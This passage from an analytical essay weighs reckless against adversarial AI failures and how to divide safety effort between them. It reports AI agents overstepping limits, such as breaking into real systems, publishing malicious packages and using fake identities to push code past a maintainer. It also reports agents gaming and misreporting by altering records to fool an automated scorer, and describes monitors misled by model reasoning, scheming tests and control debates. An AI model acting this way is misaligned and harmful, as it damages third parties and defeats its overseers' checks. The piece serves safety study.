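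Most of this research studies people attacking AI systems, so it does not directly measure how well a monitor would withstand attacks by an AI. But a monitor built from a language model is likely to have similar weaknesses, because it is the same kind of system as the ones attacked in this research.

Adversarial training of the agent itself carries the same risk as using a monitor as a training signal, because the agent may learn only to hide its bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep some checks out of the model's training, so that those checks can still provide independent evidence.

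### Whether safety should depend on outwitting the AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, accepts much of the security mindset but objects to relying on security to defeat an AI. His *non-adversarial principle* is that a design should never bring an advanced AI into conflict with its operators. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that security can stop a younger sibling from reading someone's files, and with great effort may stop a major government from doing so over the internet. But people could probably not build security that stops a much smarter AI from getting what it wants, and if they did, they would have trouble knowing it. The first line of defence should therefore be an AI that does not want to do harm.

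Every later step relies on the threat model, but the engineers may be unable to write one for an AI that can think of things they cannot.

Arbital proposes the *Omni Test*, which does not require a list of the AI's abilities. Under this test, a design has a bug if the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything, even if it is currently too weak to act. The article compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if all the planets lined up. NASA engineers would fix the software without first working out how likely that was.

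Both maintenance agents fail this test. The opposing agent would destroy the records because that is its goal, and the indifferent one would destroy them whenever that was the quickest way to finish a job. To meet Yudkowsky's principle, therefore, an AI must lack hostility and also give some weight to what it might damage.

One critic commented that the article conflated two claims. The critic thought it reasonable to assume that an AI told to maximise something will find unexpected ways to do so, but more speculative to assume that training an impressive AI may produce one that secretly pursues a different goal. The critic also argued that the article had not shown why this second problem resembles computer security. The objection concerns how likely such an AI is to arise, but it doesn't help a company that already suspects it has one.

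The main reply to Yudkowsky is that nobody can yet confirm that an AI has the right aims. A company cannot test this by giving its agent unlimited power, and an opposing agent may behave as well in tests as a safe one. Shah and colleagues say that good oversight and robust training could be enough in principle, but they expect some gaps to remain in practice. They also think researchers are far from understanding a model well enough to certify that it will produce only safe outputs. Until researchers can do so, a company that relies only on the AI's good intentions has no protection if it is wrong about them.

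DeepMind and Arbital agree more than this suggests. DeepMind's first line of defence is also to train an AI with the right aims, and Arbital allows that containment may be a sensible precaution in case that fails. DeepMind is planning for AI systems that might appear over the next few steps in capability, not for arbitrarily powerful ones. Security measures are more promising against an opponent whose abilities engineers can still estimate.

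They may differ more over what to do if the monitor catches the agent trying to destroy records. A company that trusts its security might repair the weakness and keep using the agent, since the defence worked. On Yudkowsky's view, the attempt shows that the company built the wrong AI, and blocking the attempt does not make the agent safe to use. His position seems stronger, at least for an agent likely to become more capable, because the company would have to outwit each new version.

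## Which kind of failure current AI systems show

The more likely an agent is to oppose the company using it, the more effort the company should put into outwitting it. One way to investigate how likely opposition is is to give a model the same task many times. A model that pursues a wrong goal should fail in much the same way on every attempt, while a confused model should fail differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each pattern models show.

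### Consistent and scattered errors

The researchers split a model's error on a task into two parts:

> error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour. *Variance* measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Their main measure is variance's share of the total:

> incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its attempts scatter evenly around the correct behaviour.

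For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored an attempt 1 for each automated test the code passed and 0 for each it failed. Suppose the server company tests whether the records survive a job, and they survive with probability *p*. The average squared error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). An agent that preserves the records on nine attempts in ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 90%. An agent that destroys them every time has an error of 1, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0.

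The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, all current in mid-2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, worked on real software problems, and answered safety questions on matters such as being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 attempts at each task. They also trained small models of their own to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

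In every setting, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could have explained this, because harder questions tend to need more reasoning. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question and found that longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate as shorter ones.

Model size had no such uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, which means the models learned the right goal before they could pursue it reliably.

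Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers. If the agent with 90% incoherence could average ten attempts, its variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.009 and its bias would stay the same. Averaging helps with exam questions, but a company cannot average ten attempts to move a database if the first attempt destroys it.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

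### What the measure leaves out

One objection is that a share doesn't measure the size of the harm. With a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, *p*. If an agent goes from preserving the records half the time to 99% of the time, its incoherence rises from 50% to 99% while its error falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The measure also gives no extra weight to a failure that ruins the company, so a rare, consistent failure could cause most of the damage while contributing very little to the total error.

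The set-up also leaves out deceptive models. Nobody had given these models a hidden aim, and a model that had one and recognised the test could answer correctly throughout and so add nothing to either part of the error. An opponent that sabotages a tenth of its jobs, chosen at random so that audits rarely catch it, would have an incoherence of 90%, even though every act of sabotage serves the same goal.

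A third difficulty is that variance and bias each combine several types of failure. Variance includes guesses on hard questions and lapses halfway through a long job, while bias includes mistaken beliefs about chemistry as well as wrong goals. An agent that always erases the archive because the archive is large has a consistent bias, but it is not working against anyone. High bias is therefore not a sign of an adversarial failure, though low bias would be some evidence against one simple kind of opponent.

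Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the "hot mess" theory in 2023, and his co-authors partly answer these objections in the paper. They chose a share so that they could compare what errors look like in models that err at different rates. They acknowledge that their method needs a known correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. They also divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was not significant in their tasks, but worry that it could dominate when developers specify objectives badly. They therefore recommend more work on *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

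The study gives two reasons to expect incoherence. First, a language model is not naturally an optimiser. It produces one step after another, and only a tiny fraction of the systems that do this pursue a fixed goal. Second, small deviations accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. The first reason seems weaker than the second, because developers put great effort into training agents to persist with a goal and repair their own mistakes, so the systems they build are not a random sample. The study gives a good reason to expect accidents on long tasks, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI would oppose its overseers.

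### Tests for covert behaviour

A more direct test gives the model a reason and an opportunity to hide something. *Scheming* means appearing to share the developer's aims while covertly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that the company developed with Apollo Research, which specialises in this problem. As a stand-in for scheming, the two organisations counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

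A covert action does not prove that the model has a lasting hidden goal. The most common deception in ordinary use was much simpler, such as a model claiming to have finished a task when it had not. But if the model lies to keep the user from noticing and objecting, the failure is adversarial on a small scale.

OpenAI then trained o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against covert action and reason about them before acting. The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations, which others had built independently of the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but some serious failures remained.

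The improvement was much smaller on conversations representative of real use, where the rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the rates in the tests and in these conversations differently, so they are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the improvements differ. One possible reason is that the models recognised the artificial tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. The training had also made the models more likely to recognise a test.

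The lower rate could therefore mean only that the models had learned when to hide their behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this would look the same from outside as real honesty, and its researchers relied on the models' written reasoning to tell the two apart. At the time, the company said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin scheming in seriously harmful ways.

More recent results compare one model with others. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it was compared with. This is mildly reassuring about the trend, but it provides little evidence of the absolute level of risk or of what the model would do in situations the tests did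 not cover.

### Claude models in real systems

In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents are valuable evidence because the targets were real and investigators could read long records of what the models did and wrote.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to retrieve secret information from a fictional organisation. In the three incidents, the prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed.

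The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's September assessment, this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed this. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its statements. It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to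 keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

Much of the evidence for the new explanation came from replays. The researchers restarted a model from some point in the record, often after editing what it had just seen, and checked whether it behaved differently. The table summarises the four incidents.

| Model | How it treated its targets | What made a difference in replays |
|---|---|---|
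| Claude Mythos 5 | It called them simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real | Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reliably ended its original plan |
| An internal research model | It investigated, wrongly concluded that they were simulated, and stopped when it recognised a real company | A permitted way to give up the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise | Notices that it did not have permission |
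| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It assumed they were part of the exercise, after trying to abandon the task | Anthropic has not studied this incident in the same depth |

The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. When the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, the copy judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Only about 1% of the model's actions during the run were followed by a clear statement that the evidence was real. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently once it had committed to a plan.

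When Mythos 5 was about to adopt its plan, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An honest mistake should become less common when the evidence against it improves, so this result counts against the July explanation.

The model also became harder to stop as it continued. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three more steps had followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

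The other models responded to different things. When asked, Opus 4.7 usually said that its target was a real company and that it was authorised to attack the company. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the target system saying that access was not permitted cut the model's rate of interaction with the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

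The internal research model stopped on its own in the original run, but in replays from the same point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of losing its assigned target. An agent with a further aim of its own seems unlikely to give up so readily. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times and failed because of another configuration error.

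Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. On this account, the incidents are cases of reckless task pursuit, which falls between an ordinary side effect and opposition. Two other findings fit this account less well. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time in general, but 27% of the time when they told it that its answer was a private note the operators would not read. Tools for inspecting the model's internal processing also gave weak signs that it had doubts it did not write down, though Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

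Of these experiments, the private-note comparison came closest to testing whether harm moves when the monitoring moves, but it covered only the model's answers. The main replays of the model's actions varied whether the target seemed real and whether the model had permission, so they do not show whether Mythos 5 would have behaved better if it had believed that somebody was watching.

Anthropic also engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to investigate independently. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period, initially for eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic in November about the use of AI to speed up research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*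 notes that this report is separate from the incident investigation. The findings above therefore rest on Anthropic's analysis of its own models.

### Re-enacting the incidents

Four incidents are too few to show how often a model would behave like this. Anthropic therefore built simulated versions of these incidents, in which the exercise could be solved only by going outside its permitted limits. It counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

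A second set of scenarios covered ordinary software and data tasks that the models could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. The table gives the results of both sets for selected models.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
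| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A model's rank on one measure is a poor guide to its rank on the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the other runs. Mythos 5 was by far the worst on the sandbox measure, but the older Sonnet 4.6 was worse than Mythos 5 on the other. A company that tested for only one kind of recklessness could easily choose a model that does badly on the other.

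These percentages do not estimate how often the models cause harm in ordinary work, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set an agent an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written that the situation was fake in some way, which was true of the re-enactment. The newer models might have been more careful with a real target, but they might also have convinced themselves that it was fake, as Mythos 5 did.

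The high rate for Mythos 5 also shows that consistent failure is a poor sign of opposition. A model that takes harmful actions in four runs out of five fails fairly reliably, and Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four of its original runs. Hägele and colleagues' formula would attribute a large part of such errors to bias. Yet the models seem to have failed because they were consistently willing to press on, without any plan against the overseer.

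Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training, but it found that it had removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. Employees had found the version of Mythos 5 trained without these exercises more usable, and tests at the time showed only a small decline in alignment. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake. When it continued training from an earlier stage of the same model with more exercises of this kind, the average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

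### Which safeguards would have worked

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation, like restricted permissions, does not depend on the agent's motives to be effective.

The company also ran its monitoring systems on the records. The classifiers that screen its public models for cyberattacks would have blocked the three main incidents, as would new monitors built to detect escapes from a sandbox. A more general check on risky actions by coding agents would probably have prevented two of the three. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that attack looked so much like a legitimate exercise. In a few replays, Mythos 5 tried similar actions after a refusal, and the check generally blocked those too.

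A monitor that reviews transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to mislead the monitor. A model's self-deception can apparently get its actions past a monitor as effectively as deliberate deception would.

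In another case, the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. Removing reasoning from every review would have missed that incident, so companies may need to review each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

### Deceiving a reviewer

A separate incident, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute in late July, came closer to opposition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. This time the model was meant to have internet access. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test.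 When the project's maintainer rejected the code, the model created accounts under false identities and used them to vouch for it. He rejected it again, and the attack failed.

Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its own evaluations, but concluded that the model had stayed focused on its task throughout. The maintainer's job was to protect his project, and he had no role in supervising the model. But he was checking what the model was trying to do, and the model chose its next step to defeat his check. If it had responded the same way to a refusal from an engineer at the server company, the failure would have been adversarial. It would be unwise to assume that a model distinguishes an outsider's refusal from its own overseer's.

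Replays suggest that the timing of a warning matters. Infobae reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to say that it could harm real people, the chance that the model would begin fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models were much less likely to start from the same point in the record, with rates of 0% to 13%.

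The institute's own experiments gave less reason to think that warnings work. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the model's progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and that this did not lower the rate of attack. The two groups edited different material, possibly at different stages, which could explain why their results differ.

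The same article also reports that Mythos 5 often mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse. Ordinary confusion should produce some mistakes in both directions, so errors that always favour continuing suggest that the goal of finishing the task was shaping the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out the institute's investigation, found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

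### Fooling an automated check

In the clearest published case of agents working to defeat a check, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records on its premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

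Nearly all the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, but about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in Apollo's July assessment. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check whether they had followed the rules, so they looked for ways to alter that record. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in altering it, and about 7% of the records contained actions the agents had disguised. The disguised actions the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique.

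An automated scorer is part of the overseer, and these agents chose actions according to what they expected it to detect. Their behaviour was therefore adversarial, even though it was aimed mostly at passing a test. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever the agents explained their interest in altering records, their stated aim was to fool the scorer, and they did not mention deceiving people. That distinction may matter little to a company that relies on the same records to find out what its agents have done.

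Some of the agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others to cheat. This behavior does not fit an agent that cares only about finishing its own task. It could still come from training, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings. The investigation did not cover the cause.

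Other companies' agents have hidden things too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report of 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included fabricated results and active attempts to cover tracks. In October, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. It had no satisfying explanation for either case.

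It is therefore well established that current systems can act recklessly, cause side effects, and try to defeat a particular check in order to complete or pass a task. The high rates of unauthorised changes on office tasks also suggest recklessness and side effects. None of these investigations found an agent pursuing a lasting hidden goal across tasks.

### What a search for concealment can find

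An agent that conceals its actions successfully is unlikely to appear in a list of incidents. Finding no concealed incidents is therefore stronger evidence when the search is more likely to detect them. Suppose Anthropic's search would detect 90% of concealed incidents. If there had been two, the chance of missing both would be only 1%, so finding none would be strong evidence that there were fewer than two. If the search would detect only 10%, it would have about a 5% chance of finding none even if there had been 28.

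The real figure is unknown, and the reported one could be too low. Anthropic's first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that quietly sabotaged its assigned work. Claude carried out the second stage, and the Mythos 5 incident had already shown that a model's reasoning can mislead a Claude-based monitor. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem, because they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack it had taken part in. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have. They also could not rule out subtler alterations to the records than the ones they found.

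On the other hand, the agents reasoned openly. Those at OpenAI wrote plainly about faking evidence and did not seem to disguise their thoughts, even while they tried to disguise their actions. If current models have to write out a complicated plan to carry it out, a long-running scheme would probably have left some trace in the many transcripts that investigators have read. This argument weakens if models learn to plan without writing, or if developers train them in ways that make the writing less honest.

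Investigators could measure their search's detection rate instead of guessing it. A red team could produce transcripts in which a model does something harmful and hides it as well as it can, mix them with the real ones, and count how many of the planted transcripts the search finds. The result would apply only to concealment no better than the red team's.

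## How to divide safety effort between the two

A company that cannot tell whether its agent is hiding something still has to decide how to spend its safety budget. Governments faced a similar problem after the September 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when they had to protect the same cities from terrorists and natural disasters with limited money. Researchers worked out how the best use of a budget changes when an attacker can choose where to strike.

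### Concentrating and spreading

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to divide a budget among several sites when the threat is chance and when it is an opponent. A defender should concentrate the money where it does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread it to limit the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an opponent.

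Suppose the server company keeps its records at two sites and expects one serious failure, with a possible loss of 10 at either site. Each unit of budget spent on a site reduces the possible loss there by 1, and the company has 4 units. An indifferent agent does most of its work at the first site, so the failure has an 80% chance of happening there and a 20% chance at the second. If the company spends everything on the first site, its expected loss is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. If it splits the budget evenly, it loses 8 wherever the failure happens.

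An opponent that can see the defences will strike the unprotected site. The company then loses 10 if it has concentrated its budget and 8 if it has split it. If *q* is the probability that the agent is an opponent, the two policies are equally good when:

> 6.8 × (1 − *q*) + 10 × *q* = 8

This gives *q* = 0.375, so the company should split its budget if it thinks the chance of an opponent is above 37.5%, and otherwise concentrate it.

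Golany and colleagues note that neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally. In this example, dividing the company's budget in proportion to each site's chance of an accident would give 3.2 units to the first site and 0.8 to the second.

| Division of the budget | Indifferent agent | Opponent | 20% chance of an opponent | 50% chance of an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
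| 4 and 0 | 6.8 | 10 | 7.44 | 8.4 |
| 3.2 and 0.8 | 7.28 | 9.2 | 7.66 | 8.24 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The proportional division is worse than the better of the other two at every value of *q* except 37.5%, where all three are equal.

If the opponent cannot see the defences and picks a site at random, the company's average loss from concentrating is (6 + 10)/2 = 8, the same as from splitting. Concentrating would then be at least as good as splitting, whichever agent the company has. But the opponent may guess that the company has protected the busier site and attack the other one.

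The result also changes with the number of sites. Suppose there are ten, and the accident still has an 80% chance of happening at the first. Spreading 4 units over ten sites reduces the loss at each by only 0.4, to 9.6. The company should now concentrate its budget unless it is at least 87.5% sure that it faces an opponent. The opponent is as dangerous as before, but protecting sites one at a time is now a poor way to stop it. The company faces much the same problem with an agent that has thousands of possible methods.

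### An opponent that adjusts its effort

An opponent can also choose how hard to try. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a defender who divides her spending between the two dangers and an attacker who decides how much effort to make. In the model, more defence can make the attacker try harder, to compensate for his lower chance of success, or try less, because attacking has become less worthwhile.

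In one of their examples, the chance that an attack does damage is:

> *a* / (10 × (*a* + *d* + *c*))

Here *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the spending on defence and *c* is the target's initial security. Suppose *c* is 1 and success is worth 360 units of effort to the attacker. The table shows how the attacker responds as the defender spends more, and what would happen if he kept his effort at 5.

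| Spending on defence | Attacker's best effort | Chance of damage | Chance of damage if his effort stayed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 9 | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 24 | 5 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 35 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |

A defender who ignored the attacker's reaction would overestimate the benefit of the first 8 units and underestimate the benefit of the last 11. Spending on accidents doesn't have this problem, because a storm does not get stronger when a city builds a sea wall. If an AI opponent behaves like this attacker, a modest security budget may achieve less than a company expects, and a large one may achieve more.

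Zhuang and Bier also found that the defender generally does at least as well when she commits to her defences first and lets the attacker see them. In one case, this deters an attack that would have happened if neither side could see what the other was doing. Their result concerns how much the defender spends on each target, so it doesn't contradict the advice to keep a monitor's gaps secret. A company can reveal how heavily it guards its records without revealing which commands its monitor misses.

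When there are several targets, the attacker can switch to a less defended one, so protecting any one of them achieves less. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a site was worth protecting only from terrorism when it was the sole target, but only from natural disasters once there was a second, more attractive target. They concluded that having many targets makes it relatively better to spend on protection from natural disasters and on measures that work against every kind of emergency. They suggested that the US Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to emphasise terrorism so strongly over disaster preparedness.

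They exempted broad measures such as intelligence and border security from this criticism, since these do not depend on guessing the target. They also described their results as mainly qualitative, because the quantities in the model are hard to estimate. The model assumes that each side knows the other's aims and abilities, which is a strong assumption to make about a terrorist, and perhaps even more so about an AI.

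### Working where effort changes the outcome most

Researchers who agree about how likely each danger is can still disagree about where to direct effort, because some problems are easier to improve than others. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes this argument with a curve on which progress has the largest effect when the chance of success is near 50%. For example, a project that doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster raises the chance of success from 50% to about 67%, but from 1% to only about 2%.

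| Chance of avoiding disaster before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Shlegeris concludes that people who think catastrophe is unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, because the odds of catastrophe in those scenarios are closer to even. People who think catastrophe is likely should instead work on scenarios that are better than they expect.

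By this reasoning, a company might sensibly put most of its effort into the less likely danger. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent is indifferent, in which case its existing safeguards are 99% likely to prevent a disaster. There is a 10% chance that the agent is an opponent, in which case the safeguards have a 50% chance of working. Doubling the odds that the safeguards work against an indifferent agent adds about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 percentage points to the overall chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling the odds that they work against an opponent adds about 0.1 × 16.7 = 1.67 points. But if the opponent were so capable that the safeguards had only a 1% chance of working, the same improvement would add only about 0.1 points, and the company should focus on preventing accidents instead.

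Google DeepMind's decision to set mistakes aside makes sense in these terms. If ordinary engineering has already made severe harm from mistakes very unlikely, further work on them would add little. But the argument depends on companies doing that engineering, and even Anthropic, a leading developer, failed to isolate its test environments properly.

The conclusion also changes for smaller losses. With no check in place, the indifferent maintenance agent has about a 61% chance of getting through a month without destroying records, and doubling the odds would raise that to about 76%. Preventing accidents is therefore well worth the server company's money, even if it is a poor use of a laboratory's budget for preventing global catastrophe.

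### Resilience and badly specified goals

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study of agent reliability, predict in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. A resilient society can absorb and recover from even those failures that nobody predicted. For AI systems themselves, they favour tools that engineers already know, such as fail-safes, circuit breakers, monitoring and limited permissions.

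This approach does not require anyone to know what an AI wants. If a company can restore its records within an hour, it matters much less whether carelessness or hostility destroyed them. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that drastic restrictions meant to contain a superintelligent AI could leave society more fragile if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting an AI with important ones. This should filter out many unreliable systems, but not an opponent that behaves well until it is trusted. They see deception as an engineering problem that developers can address through testing. Whether testing is enough depends on how well an AI can recognise the tests. Resilience also helps little with irreversible losses, so the case for it is stronger for customer records than for the most extreme scenarios.

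Hägele and colleagues reach a different recommendation from evidence that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer. They say their results make work on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important within alignment research. If an AI is less likely to pursue a goal of its own consistently, then the harm it does consistently is more likely to come from the goal its developers trained it on.

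The recommendation looks sound even for someone who doubts the prediction. An agent whose objective counts only finished jobs may destroy records because nothing in the objective gives it a reason to keep them. If its training also rewards work that merely looks finished, it may learn to fool whoever checks the work, as the OpenAI agents tried to do with an automated scorer. Fixing the objective could prevent both kinds of failure, but it would not address an aim the agent acquired in some other way.

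### Plausible but wrong research

*The Case Against AI Control Research*, by John Wentworth (2025), is the most direct challenge to putting safety effort into defending against opposition. Control research develops security measures against an AI that is trying to cause harm. Its supporters hope to use the first highly capable AI systems, which might be roughly as able as people, to solve the harder problem of aligning much more powerful ones. Wentworth accepts as sensible the estimates that these early systems have a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully, but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

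In the scenario Wentworth considers typical, a developer asks an early system how to align a superintelligent successor. The system produces work that looks good but is wrong, which he calls slop. The developer cannot safely test the answer by building the successor, so it convinces itself that the problem is solved and builds the successor anyway. Even if a researcher examined the early system and correctly concluded that it was not scheming, the system's research would still be wrong.

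This failure is systematic rather than random, even though the AI is not an adversary trying to get past a check. In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth argues that reviewers of hard-to-check work have predictable biases, and that training on their ratings rewards an AI for appealing to those biases. This can produce wrong answers that are especially convincing to those reviewers. Counting clean trials would not help, because the reviewers would record the wrong answers as successes.

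One commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions* asks why an AI that produces slop, such as safety ideas that only sound good, would do any better at designing a more powerful successor. Wentworth has answered similar doubts by arguing that AI performs worse as results get harder to check. A developer can see whether a new model scores higher on a test, but may have no test for whether a plan to align a superintelligence will work. His scenario therefore depends on capabilities research being much easier to check than safety research.

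Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of the field's limitations. But he did not think it showed that control should receive less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He considers it clearly valuable to stop early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research. In his view, control also includes getting useful research out of a scheming AI, but not out of an honest AI that makes mistakes.

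About eight months later, Wentworth replied that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had made a detailed case for his view.

Another commenter put invented numbers into Wentworth's model to test whether it supported his conclusion. The commenter assumed that early systems pose a 10% risk, that superintelligence poses a 99% risk, and that each billion dollars spent on either problem improves the odds of surviving it by the same factor. The commenter concluded that both kinds of research deserve billions of dollars.

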